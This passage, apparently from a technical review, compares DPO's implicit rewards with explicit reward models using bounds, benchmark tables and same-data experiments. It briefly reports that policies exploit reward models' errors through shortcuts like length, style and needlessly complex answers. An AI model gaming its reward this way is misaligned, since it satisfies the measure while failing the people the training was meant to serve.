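The finite-sample bounds put numbers on coverage and on the amount of data, but assume away the problem of limited networks. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, assume that the policy class contains the best policy for every reward in the allowed range. They then give this bound for DPO, which they take from earlier work:

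J(π*) − J(π_DPO) ≤ constant × √( C · R² · e⁴ᴿ · log(|Π|/δ) / N )

The left side is how far DPO's policy falls short of the best one on the RLHF objective. N is the number of comparisons, R is the largest possible reward, and |Π| is the number of policies that the network can represent. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. C measures coverage. Each policy has an average, over its own responses, of the ratio between its probability and the dataset's, and C is the largest value of this average in the class.

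In the three-response example, suppose 1% of the responses in the dataset are C and the rest are split equally between A and B. The coverage term is 1.8 for the policy near the reference and 64 for the policy that mostly answers C. It would be 100 for a policy that always answers C, and if C never appeared in the dataset, the bound would be infinite. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

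The exponential term grows much faster. Raising R from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of comparisons that the bound requires by 218, because you learn little from a comparison when people nearly always agree. If one response is better by 5 points, about one person in 150 will prefer the other response, and if it is better by 10 points, about one in 22,000. Telling these two cases apart takes hundreds of labels, although the best policies for them are very different. Because this is an upper bound, real training may need far less data. All known methods that learn only from rankings, not just DPO, depend exponentially on R. Collecting new responses from the policy during training can limit this dependence to less important terms.

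Viano and colleagues avoid this problem by also using ratings, which measure how much better the chosen response is. One of their methods, ML-RDPO, adds to the DPO loss the squared difference between the rating gap and the implicit reward gap, divided by twice the variance V of the ratings' noise. In the new bound, the factor that depends on R is the smaller of R²eᴿ and R² + V. With R = 5 and V = 0.01, the first is about 3,710 and the second about 25, so the bound requires roughly 150 times fewer comparisons. The coverage term stays the same, because ratings of A and B give no information about C.

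A second method, RDPO, subtracts a scaled rating gap from the implicit reward gap inside the DPO loss. Its guarantee is about as good as the better of the guarantees for DPO alone and for the ratings alone, provided the scale matches the ratings' accuracy. Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, and tested each on two benchmarks. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six comparisons. When they swapped the two ratings on up to 30% of the pairs, RDPO lost little with moderate weight on the ratings but got worse quickly with heavy weight. Ratings therefore help when they are accurate, but a developer has to guess their accuracy when choosing the scale.

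### Reward models also err off the data

An explicit reward model has no labels for C either, and RLHF can exploit its mistakes. If the reward model in the three-response example gave C a score of 5 by accident, it would still fit every comparison of A with B perfectly. The best policy under the KL penalty would then answer C 95% of the time, more often than the worst policy in the table. The reward table kept C at zero by default, but a neural network's score for an unfamiliar response depends on how the network generalizes.

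Song and colleagues concede that their counterexample would also work against RLHF if the reward model could give unlimited scores. Xu and colleagues write that PPO can also exploit a reward model's failures, for instance by writing needlessly complex answers. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, report that policies exploit shortcuts such as length and style under both explicit and implicit rewards. The KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit an error, but it doesn't distinguish mistaken high scores from correct ones.

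Comparing trained policies can't settle which reward is better outside the training data, because several things change at once. Xu and colleagues' best results for PPO come from programming contests, where Code Llama 34B solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, 15.2% after SFT alone and none after DPO. PPO's reward there came from test cases, not a learned reward model that could make errors. On SafeRLHF, they had the policy write new responses, labeled them with a learned reward model, and repeated DPO. After two rounds, 99.7% of the answers were safe, about the same as PPO's 99.6%, but PPO's were much more helpful according to the dataset's official scorer. Training on on-policy responses closed a large gap in safety, but it also relied on an explicit reward model, which DPO is designed to avoid.

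Song and colleagues suggest that the remaining advantage of RLHF may come from the reward model generalizing better than the policy's implicit reward. Their theory can't test this because it assumes both rewards are equally accurate on the reference model's responses. Measuring the difference in generalization requires training an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference pairs, then scoring the same unfamiliar responses with both.

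## Implicit rewards of released models on public benchmarks

An easier but rougher comparison uses models that developers have already released. Public benchmarks report the reward accuracy of DPO policies and explicit reward models on the same preference pairs. These models differ in much more than the kind of reward, so gaps in accuracy are hard to interpret.

### How a benchmark scores a DPO-trained model

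A benchmark supplies a prompt and two finished responses, so no model has to generate text. The evaluator runs both the policy and the reference model over each response, and the pair counts as correct if the chosen response has the higher log-ratio. With four candidates, the right response must have the highest log-ratio.

Scoring a response takes one forward pass with an explicit reward model and two with a DPO policy, one through the policy and one through its reference model. Lambert and colleagues point out that the two models can run one after the other, so the second pass adds time but not memory. It is harder to obtain the right reference model.

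### RewardBench in 2024

The RewardBench leaderboard covered more than 80 models in 2024. Its 2,985 main pairs are divided into four sections on ordinary chat, chat with trick questions ("Chat Hard"), safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). A fifth section averages four older test sets of human preferences. The overall score gives the first four sections equal weight and the fifth half as much. The table shows accuracies in percent for three explicit reward models and three DPO models.

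| Model | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Older sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Explicit | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 | 81.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | Implicit | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 | 77.4 |
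| Tulu-2-DPO-70B | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 | 76.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | Implicit | 91.6 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 53.5 | 73.4 |

Tulu-2-DPO-70B scored 13 points lower than ArmoRM, an explicit reward model about a ninth of its size. Part of that gap comes from the starting models, since ArmoRM builds on Llama 3 and Tulu 2 on the older Llama 2. Zephyr-7B-alpha and RM-Mistral-7B, which both start from Mistral 7B, differ by 6 points, or 4 without the older sets. Explicit reward models did not always score higher than DPO models. The weakest explicit model on the leaderboard scored 45.4, below random guessing, while the DPO models ranged from 49.7 to 77.4.

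The difference between implicit and explicit reward models is clearest on the older sets. The leading DPO models scored between 48% and 56% on them, close to guessing, while the leading explicit models scored 71% to 75%. Some explicit models further down the leaderboard, such as UltraRM, had an advantage because their developers trained them on data from the same sources. The Starling models did not, and the larger one still scored 71.4%. The older sets contain about 17,000 pairs, so the gap is far too large to be sampling error, but it could still come from the preference data that DPO developers happened to use.

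Training data alone can change a score substantially. Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered the UltraFeedback preference pairs. Alpha scored 74.3% on safety and beta 61.0%, a difference that Lambert and colleagues attribute to the removal of refusals from the data. Developers built these policies to write answers, and some expect a separate safety classifier to screen the output, so a low safety score for such a policy may reflect a deliberate choice. Isolating the effect of the kind of reward requires comparisons that hold the training data fixed, such as one on the benchmark RM-Bench.

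### Scoring without the reference model

Lambert and colleagues also scored DPO models by the policy's probability alone, without the reference model. They list fourteen models in the table but give the number as ten in the caption. Accuracy averaged over the four main sections fell for every model, by 4.5 to 18.0 points, and by 11.6 on average. The averages with the reference model are up to 4 points higher than the main leaderboard implies, perhaps because the test used an earlier version of the benchmark. The drops are therefore more reliable than the accuracies themselves.

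| Model | With reference | Without | Change in Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

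Safety and Chat Hard account for most of the loss, while reasoning accuracy hardly changed or rose. Most of the reasoning pairs compare working code with a buggy version that differs by a token or two. The two responses are almost equally long, so ranking by probability does not favour the shorter one, and a model that is competent in the programming language will usually assign the working version a higher probability. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes the knowledge both models share and leaves only what preference training changed. The raw probabilities were much less useful on safety, possibly because developers teach a model when to refuse mainly after pretraining.

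Using the wrong reference model is worse than using none. When Lambert and colleagues replaced the correct reference model with a similar base model, accuracy fell to about chance. The log-ratio then includes every difference between the two base models, summed over hundreds of tokens, which can outweigh the effect of preference training.

Evaluators can use the wrong reference model without knowing it, because some developers, including those of the Qwen1.5 chat models, say only that they trained "with DPO", without naming the reference. With the reference that the benchmark assumed, Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 53.6% on ordinary chat pairs, on which nearly every other model of its size did well. Removing the reference raised its chat accuracy by 36 points. A mismatched reference could explain this, but the same reference gave the model 69.1% on Chat Hard, among the best results for any DPO model,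 so it can't have been entirely wrong. Mixtral's developers were equally vague, but its accuracy dropped sharply without the assumed reference, which suggests that the evaluators guessed well.

### Pairs that style can separate

Many of RewardBench's easier chat pairs compare a strong model with a weak one, for instance GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B. A model that rewards polished writing will get nearly all of them right. For one Chat Hard subset, GPT-4 wrote prompts similar to but different from the originals. The rejected responses answer those altered prompts, so they can look good without answering the original ones. Zephyr-7B-Gemma, a DPO model, scored 95.8% on ordinary chat and 17.4% on this subset. Tulu-2-DPO-13B scored 95.8% and 25.0%, and Starling-RM-7B, an explicit reward model, scored 98.0% and 23.9%. Scores this far below 50% mean that both the implicit and explicit reward models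 usually gave the wrong answer the higher reward, a fault that their ordinary chat scores don't reveal.

The 447 mathematics pairs have a similar problem. Each contains a human-written solution and an incorrect one from a language model, so a scorer could choose the correct solution by recognizing that a human wrote it. Lambert and colleagues warn of such spurious cues in the reasoning section.

Some pairs also favor a DPO policy because it wrote the chosen response. In one chat subset of 95 pairs, Tulu-2-DPO-70B wrote every chosen response. A policy's own responses have a positive implicit reward on average, whatever it learned, so this policy's score of 100% there is weak evidence that it recognizes good answers. Several unrelated models also scored 100%, so the advantage probably changed little here. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this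 bias in explicit reward models, which ranked text from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models did.

### Requests for a particular style

The most recent benchmark with DPO entries, *RMGAP* from May 2026, is built so that always favoring one style doesn't help a reward model. It has 1,097 sets of four responses, which seven language models wrote to differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response is paired with a request that it suits better than the other three do. In one set, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting court documents, and a long, casual explanation suits someone preparing a workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of every request bring the total to 13,164 prompts.

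Each response is therefore correct for only one of the four requests. A scorer that always prefers the longer of two responses will be right for only one of their two requests. Any score that ignores the prompt ranks exactly 50% of pairs correctly and picks the best of four responses 25% of the time.

| Model | Reward | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
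| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |

The DPO models' lead over guessing is small but real, given nearly 40,000 comparisons. The Skywork model is also newer, from 2025, while Tulu 3 is from 2024 and Zephyr from 2023. The two Tulu 3 models, which share a starting model, differ by 7.3 points, half the gap to Skywork. This is better evidence for a difference between implicit and explicit rewards than the whole leaderboard, but it is only one pair. RM-Mistral-7B did no better than guessing, although it had beaten Tulu-2-DPO-70B on RewardBench two years earlier. A result that close to 50% may come from a fault in how the evaluators ran the model.

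*RMGAP* measures whether a reward responds to the style a user asks for. Its mathematics and code answers were all verified as correct, and it excludes refusals, so the results don't show how well a DPO policy detects mistakes or harmful answers. The requests and responses are also synthetic, so rankings could differ on human-written text.

### Confidence after rewriting

*Reward Auditor* (December 2025) measures how much editing the prompt or responses lowers a reward's confidence, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers the chosen response. It computes confidence before and after each of ten edits, then divides the average loss by the standard deviation of the losses. Five edits change the prompt, such as by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five change the responses, such as by translating them or replacing words with synonyms.

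Only two of the 26 models are DPO policies, and their results on chat pairs are opposite. Tulu-2-DPO-13B was one of only four models with no statistically significant loss of confidence under any change. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct kept its confidence when the prompt changed but lost confidence under all five response changes. The loss was 0.91 standard deviations for Markdown formatting, 0.77 for lengthening, 0.70 for a combination of translation, lengthening and Markdown, 0.46 for translation alone and 0.27 for synonyms. Large losses on longer responses would also fit a score computed without a reference model, which the method uses when no reference is available.

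Neither result measures how often the policy ranks pairs correctly. A reward that gave every pair a 50% chance would show no drop in confidence. A DPO policy's confidence also depends on β, although its accuracy does not. If a rewrite reduces the gap between two log-ratios from 20 to 10, confidence falls from 88% to 73% with β = 0.1 but stays above 99.9% with β = 1. The same policy could therefore pass or fail the audit depending on the β the evaluators used.

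### RewardBench 2 and the usefulness of a high score

RewardBench 2 tests rewards on 1,865 new prompts, mostly by asking for the best of four responses, so guessing scores about 25%. The strongest explicit model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1%. None of the published results is for an implicit reward, although the log-ratio would work in this format. For the entries labelled "Tulu 8B DPO", Malik and colleagues trained a new explicit reward model starting from the DPO policy. It scored 68.7%, against 68.2% for one that started from the SFT model, so the DPO stage made little difference to the explicit reward.

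They also tested whether a higher score makes a reward model more useful. It generally did for choosing the best of 16 sampled answers. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. In reinforcement learning, a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. PPO started from the Tulu 3 8B SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. It reached 60.2 with a reward model that had scored only 49.8% on the benchmark, but 54.5 with one that had scored 72.9% and came from a different starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The DPO policy, which used no separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

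*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the top models on the original RewardBench, higher scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. An implicit reward always has the same starting model as the policy it comes from, so it would avoid the mismatch that hurt PPO here. It might therefore be more useful for further training of that policy than its benchmark accuracy suggests, but Malik and colleagues ran PPO only with explicit reward models.

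## Implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same data

Two studies compared DPO policies with explicit reward models trained from the same starting model on the same pairs, and got opposite results. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that explicit reward models rank unfamiliar pairs better, whereas *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO models do.

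### Accuracy on familiar and outside data

Lin and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B and the Mistral-7B SFT model behind Zephyr. They trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data (HH), UltraFeedback, and about 22,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers.

They then tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its own training set and on five outside sets. Two were the other training sets. The rest were Nectar (GPT-4 judgments of responses from several models), WebGPT (human judgments of answers to questions from a Reddit forum), and the human comparisons of summaries. They repeated everything with three random seeds, for a total of 27 runs for each kind of reward. The table shows reward accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds, for six of the nine combinations.

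| Starting model | Training set | Familiar, implicit | Familiar, explicit | Outside, implicit | Outside, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 ± 1.0 | 75.3 ± 0.6 | 59.2 ± 0.3 | 62.2 ± 0.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH | 70.8 ± 0.7 | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 59.7 ± 0.7 | 64.1 ± 0.4 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 ± 3.7 | 79.1 ± 3.3 | 64.3 ± 1.4 | 65.3 ± 3.1 |
| Gemma-7B | HH | 75.3 ± 1.7 | 71.7 ± 0.2 | 66.3 ± 1.0 | 68.3 ± 0.5 |
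| Mistral-7B | HH | 70.7 ± 2.2 | 72.3 ± 0.1 | 63.2 ± 1.5 | 68.1 ± 0.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 ± 0.6 | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | 69.2 ± 0.3 |

On data like the training data, the implicit and explicit reward models were about equally accurate. Both averaged about 77% over the nine combinations, and the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of runs. On outside data, the explicit model had the higher average accuracy in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, and was more accurate in over 90% of runs. Lin and colleagues report that using the implicit reward lowered accuracy by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. The 7-point drop must come from a finer breakdown of the results, since none of the nine averages differs by more than 4.9 points.

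With Gemma-7B trained on HH, the implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit reward on held-out HH pairs but 2.0 points less accurate on datasets other than HH. A developer who chose between the two by validation accuracy on HH would have picked the one that did worse on new data.

Moving to outside datasets affected accuracy far more than the type of reward model did. Averaged over the nine combinations, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 66.3% for the explicit models and from 76.7% to 63.5% for the implicit rewards. Some of that fall probably comes from the outside datasets, which differ in how consistent their labels are and in whether people or GPT-4 supplied them.

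In Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B results, the explicit model was ahead on 11 of the 15 comparisons on outside test sets. After training on HH, it led by 5.0 points on Nectar and 4.7 on Arena. After training on Arena, the implicit reward led by about a point on both UltraFeedback and Nectar.

They suggest that the implicit reward does worst when both prompts and responses differ a lot from the training data, and that Arena and Nectar are alike because both are chat data. This doesn't fit all of their numbers. Nectar takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback, yet the explicit model trained on UltraFeedback was 4.3 points ahead on Nectar. The breakdown also shows the explicit model leading by an average of only 0.8 points for the Arena-trained Gemma-2B, compared with 3.0 in the table above. The breakdown may describe a single run, in which case a one-point exception means little.

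### Changing only the prompts or only the responses

The outside test sets differ from the training data in several ways at once, so Lin and colleagues ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. One tested prompt shift, where the test prompts come from a different source than the training prompts. They trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which the same labellers had judged.

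Under response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from other models. To test this, the reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, and two versions of Llama 3 8B generated new responses to its validation prompts. One was the standard instruction-tuned version and the other had been through several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 then labelled the new responses with the procedure used to build UltraFeedback.

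The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one under both shifts. The second test is cleaner because the first also changes the responses, since a summary of a news article reads differently from a summary of a Reddit post. Both tests used the smallest of the three models, which had the largest average gap in the main experiment, 3.7 points compared with 1.4 for Gemma-7B.

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues' DPO policy handled the same shift from Reddit posts to news articles better than their PPO policy did. A policy may therefore generalize well to new prompts when generating responses but less well when scoring them, although the 2023 result depends as much on how well PPO worked as on the reward.

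In practice, prompt shift occurs when a developer uses a reward trained on one kind of prompt to label responses to another kind. Response shift occurs whenever the policy changes and its new responses need scores. Lin and colleagues found that the explicit reward also gave better labels than the implicit one in that setting.

### Exceptions on RewardBench

Lin and colleagues scored the Gemma-2B models on RewardBench too. The results are averages over the four main sections.

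| Training set | Implicit | Explicit | Reasoning section, implicit | Reasoning section, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 60.1 | 56.3 | 73.6 | 62.0 |
| HH | 61.6 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 83.0 |

The Arena-trained model reverses the usual result, mostly because of its lead in reasoning. It also did better on ordinary chat (95.8% against 89.6%) but worse on safety (33.3% against 37.7%). Both safety scores are below chance, which suggests that training on Arena voters' choices led both rewards to prefer the answers RewardBench counts as wrong. Lin and colleagues call the reversal surprising and leave the reasoning results unexplained, noting that none of their training sets tests reasoning. The table gives no spread across seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the 3.8-point difference would appear again in a second run.

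### The opposite result on RM-Bench

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect a small mistake. In a typical chat pair, one answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the other has the same sentence with "entanglement" instead. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses. For chat, Liu and colleagues prompted it to insert a factual error into a correct answer, and people checked the result. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one correct and one incorrect. In the safety section, the wrong answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

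Each response is written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the three "easy" comparisons, the incorrect response does in the three "hard" ones, and the styles match in the three "normal" ones. A reward that increases only with length and formatting will score near 100% on the easy comparisons and near zero on the hard ones.

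Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward using models from the Tulu 2.5 series, which the Allen Institute for AI had trained from Tulu 2 13B. Four datasets each have a DPO policy and an explicit reward model trained on them. They describe a sample of 60,000 pairs from each dataset, although the public Arena set has only about 33,000 conversations. They used Tulu 2 13B as the reference model for scoring.

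| Accuracy in percent | HH | StackExchange | Nectar | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Explicit reward model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |
| DPO policy's probability alone | 54.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| Implicit reward, same-style pairs only | 63.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 60.2 |
| Explicit reward model, same-style pairs only | 61.4 | 60.3 | 55.5 | 54.2 |

The implicit reward outscored the explicit reward models on all four datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Without the reference model, the DPO policies lost 6 to 14 points and scored below the explicit models on every dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO's advantage likely comes from the reference model.

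The results don't quite support that. DPO fits the log-ratio, and Lambert and colleagues had seen a similar drop in performance on RewardBench when they removed the reference model. The drop shows that the implicit reward needs its reference model, but not that the reference model makes it better than an explicit reward.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading with a later experiment that used the policy's log probability as the reward, without a reference model. Compared with explicit reward models, this version had the same strengths and weaknesses as the standard implicit reward. A reference model therefore seems to matter mainly when the training loss contained one.

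However, an explicit model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was the most accurate of the nearly 40 models on RM-Bench, at 70.1%. The best DPO model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, came fourteenth with 64.8%. These models were trained on different data, so their scores are only loosely comparable with those of the Tulu 2.5 pairs.

### Why the two studies disagree

Style is the most likely explanation, because a preference for long, formatted answers helps on ordinary preference data but not on RM-Bench as a whole. The explicit model trained on Arena data has this preference, scoring 87.0% on easy comparisons and 15.5% on hard ones. The DPO model trained on the same data scored 82.8% and 29.5%.

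But style can't be the whole explanation, because the implicit reward also led on same-style pairs for every dataset, by 4.8 points on average. Most of that lead comes from the 183 chat prompts, where the implicit reward was ahead by 7.6 to 13.4 points. Over mathematics, code and safety together, its average lead was only about 1.5 points, and the HH-trained explicit model was slightly ahead. In chat pairs like the one about Schrödinger's cat, a single wrong fact separates the responses, whereas Lin and colleagues' test sets mostly record which of two quite different answers someone liked better. Both studies could be right if the implicit reward is better at detecting a wrong fact but worse at predicting which of two quite different answers people prefer.

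It is unclear which task matters more. Liu and colleagues report that explicit reward models' scores on RM-Bench correlated at 0.55 with the quality of policies trained on them with PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. That is an argument for tests of small mistakes, but the correlation is based on four reward models, has a p-value of 0.07 and doesn't cover implicit rewards.

Tuning could also account for differences of this size. Lin and colleagues chose the settings for both kinds of reward model by their accuracy on UltraFeedback with the two Gemma models, then used the best ones for every other run. The explicit models trained for one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the DPO policies trained for two epochs at 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.03.

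For Gemma-7B, validation accuracy across the listed settings ranged from 78.1% to 80.5% for the implicit reward and from 80.0% to 81.4% for the explicit model. The implicit reward's range is nearly as wide as the average gap between the two on outside data. The settings that suit UltraFeedback may not suit Arena, which is much smaller, or Mistral. For the Tulu 2.5 models, it is unclear how well either reward model was tuned for scoring.

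The explicit models' lead on outside data also depends on the starting model. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, it averaged 3.7 points for Gemma-2B, 1.4 for Gemma-7B and 3.2 for Mistral-7B. The two 7B models differ too much for size alone to explain the lead, so these results give little reason to expect a small lead for a 13-billion-parameter model.

In Lin and colleagues' results, the explicit model's lead is larger than the variation between seeds in eight of the nine combinations. The exception is Gemma-7B trained on Arena, where the lead is 1.0 point and the explicit model's standard deviation is 3.1. If the two kinds of model were really equal, the explicit model would be unlikely to lead in all nine combinations, even allowing for their shared test sets.

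RM-Bench has one implicit and one explicit reward model per dataset. In Lin and colleagues' runs, the implicit reward model's out-of-distribution accuracy varied by 0.3 to 1.5 points between seeds, so the 2.0-point lead on HH might disappear if the models were retrained. The leads of 4.7 points on Nectar and 5.3 on Arena would probably remain.

The studies share two training sets, HH and Arena, and their results on these agree more than the headline results suggest. Lin and colleagues' explicit lead was largest after training on HH, at 3.8 points on average, and smallest after training on Arena, at 2.0. On RM-Bench, the implicit lead was smallest for HH and largest for Arena. The exception on RewardBench also came from training on Arena. Two datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but which kind of reward does better may depend on the preference data. A plausible reason is that Arena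 voters reward style heavily, and an explicit model learns this more thoroughly than a DPO policy does, as the 15.5% on hard comparisons suggests.

### Later comparisons

Razin and colleagues repeated the same-data comparison in 2025 with six newer instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They again used three seeds but trained on a much smaller set of 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Each test set had 200 pairs. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

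| Test set | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (familiar) | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| RewardBench code | 83.0 | 75.4 |

The explicit model was more accurate on familiar pairs in all 18 matched runs. It also stayed ahead when GPT-4.1 reworded or translated the responses, which Razin and colleagues attribute to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. Under domain shift, however, the implicit reward was better in 78% of runs on RewardBench mathematics and in 72% on code, with the other code runs tied. The result on code was similar after training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems, with accuracy of 74.0% for the implicit reward and 60.4% for the explicit one.

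These results conflict with Lin and colleagues' 2024 experiment in two ways. They found that implicit and explicit reward models performed almost equally on familiar data, whereas here the two are 10.6 points apart. Their Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback also scored 11 points lower on RewardBench's reasoning category with the implicit reward than with the explicit one, while Razin and colleagues' models scored higher with the implicit reward on both parts of that category.

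The number of training pairs is the most likely cause. An UltraFeedback run in the 2024 experiment used about 100,000 pairs. With 2,000 pairs, the explicit models scored at about chance on the mathematics questions, and they may have had too few pairs to learn anything that transfers. An implicit reward model may need more pairs than an explicit one to do well on data like its training data, but fewer to be useful on very different data. Varying the number of pairs within a dataset would test this directly, but neither study did so.

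Tuning is a less likely cause because Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they tried other learning rates and values of β on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both kinds of reward also fitted the training pairs with accuracy above 99%. The high score on mathematics warrants some caution because the correct solutions in that part of RewardBench are all human-written.

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, measured implicit rewards on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, without explicit models for comparison. They divided each log-ratio by the response's length. After standard DPO, accuracy was 71% to 81% on UltraFeedback, 53% to 60% on HH and 64% to 68% on HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people rated for helpfulness. Accuracy on HH was also low for an explicit reward model in Lin and colleagues'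 breakdown, where Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback scored 58.0% with the explicit reward and 56.8% with the implicit one.

Im and colleagues mainly studied a modified DPO loss that penalizes any change in the total probability of the two responses in a pair, again adjusted for length. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.2% on UltraFeedback and from 68.2% to 75.0% on HelpSteer2, but lowered it from 59.6% to 58.7% on HH. For OLMo 7B, it raised accuracy on all three datasets by 0.3 to 2.1 points. The UltraFeedback figure for Mistral, 94.28, is probably a misprint, because it is also the model's win rate on another benchmark.

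Adding an SFT term on the chosen response had a much larger effect, cutting the Llama model's accuracy on familiar pairs from 74.7% to 37.7%, well below guessing. Im and colleagues had tuned every method for the quality of the policies' written answers, yet the DPO-plus-SFT policy also wrote poorly, with a length-controlled win rate of 4.1% on AlpacaEval 2 against 21.7% for plain DPO. The implicit reward's accuracy can therefore change by far more than the 3 points that separated it from an explicit reward in 2024, depending on the loss and on what the developer tuned for.

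## Whether a policy must learn to generate good answers in order to judge them

One explanation for the lower accuracy of implicit rewards starts from the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Checking a finished Sudoku grid takes a minute, while solving one can take an hour. Computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap. Applied to reward models, the argument runs as follows:

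1. On many tasks, judging a response takes less skill than writing a good one.
2. An explicit reward model only judges. DPO trains the model that writes, and a response's implicit reward rises only when the policy becomes more likely to write it.
3. DPO must therefore learn to write good responses in order to score them well. With the same data and the same network, its implicit reward should be less accurate.

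Researchers disagree about whether a policy must be able to write good responses in order to score them well. Lin and colleagues mentioned this idea in 2024 as a conjecture from earlier work. Few people doubt that some tasks have a gap between judging responses and writing them.

### Why learning a reward first could help

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) developed the argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to explain why RLHF policies usually beat DPO policies. They note that one might expect no difference, because an explicit reward model learns only from the preference pairs and the starting model, which DPO also has, and sampling new responses and scoring them with the reward model adds no human judgments. They also prove that RLHF and DPO give the same policies if training is exact, the network can represent the best policies, and the explicit reward model can represent all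 the rewards that a policy can define and no others.

In their experiments, though, training an explicit reward model first helped. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same SFT model and the same roughly 93,000 preference pairs for DPO and for the explicit reward model. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates (in percent) against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three seeds.

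| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The loss and the training settings were the same throughout. A second pass of ordinary DPO over the pairs raised the smaller model to only 52.2%, so extra training doesn't explain the gain.

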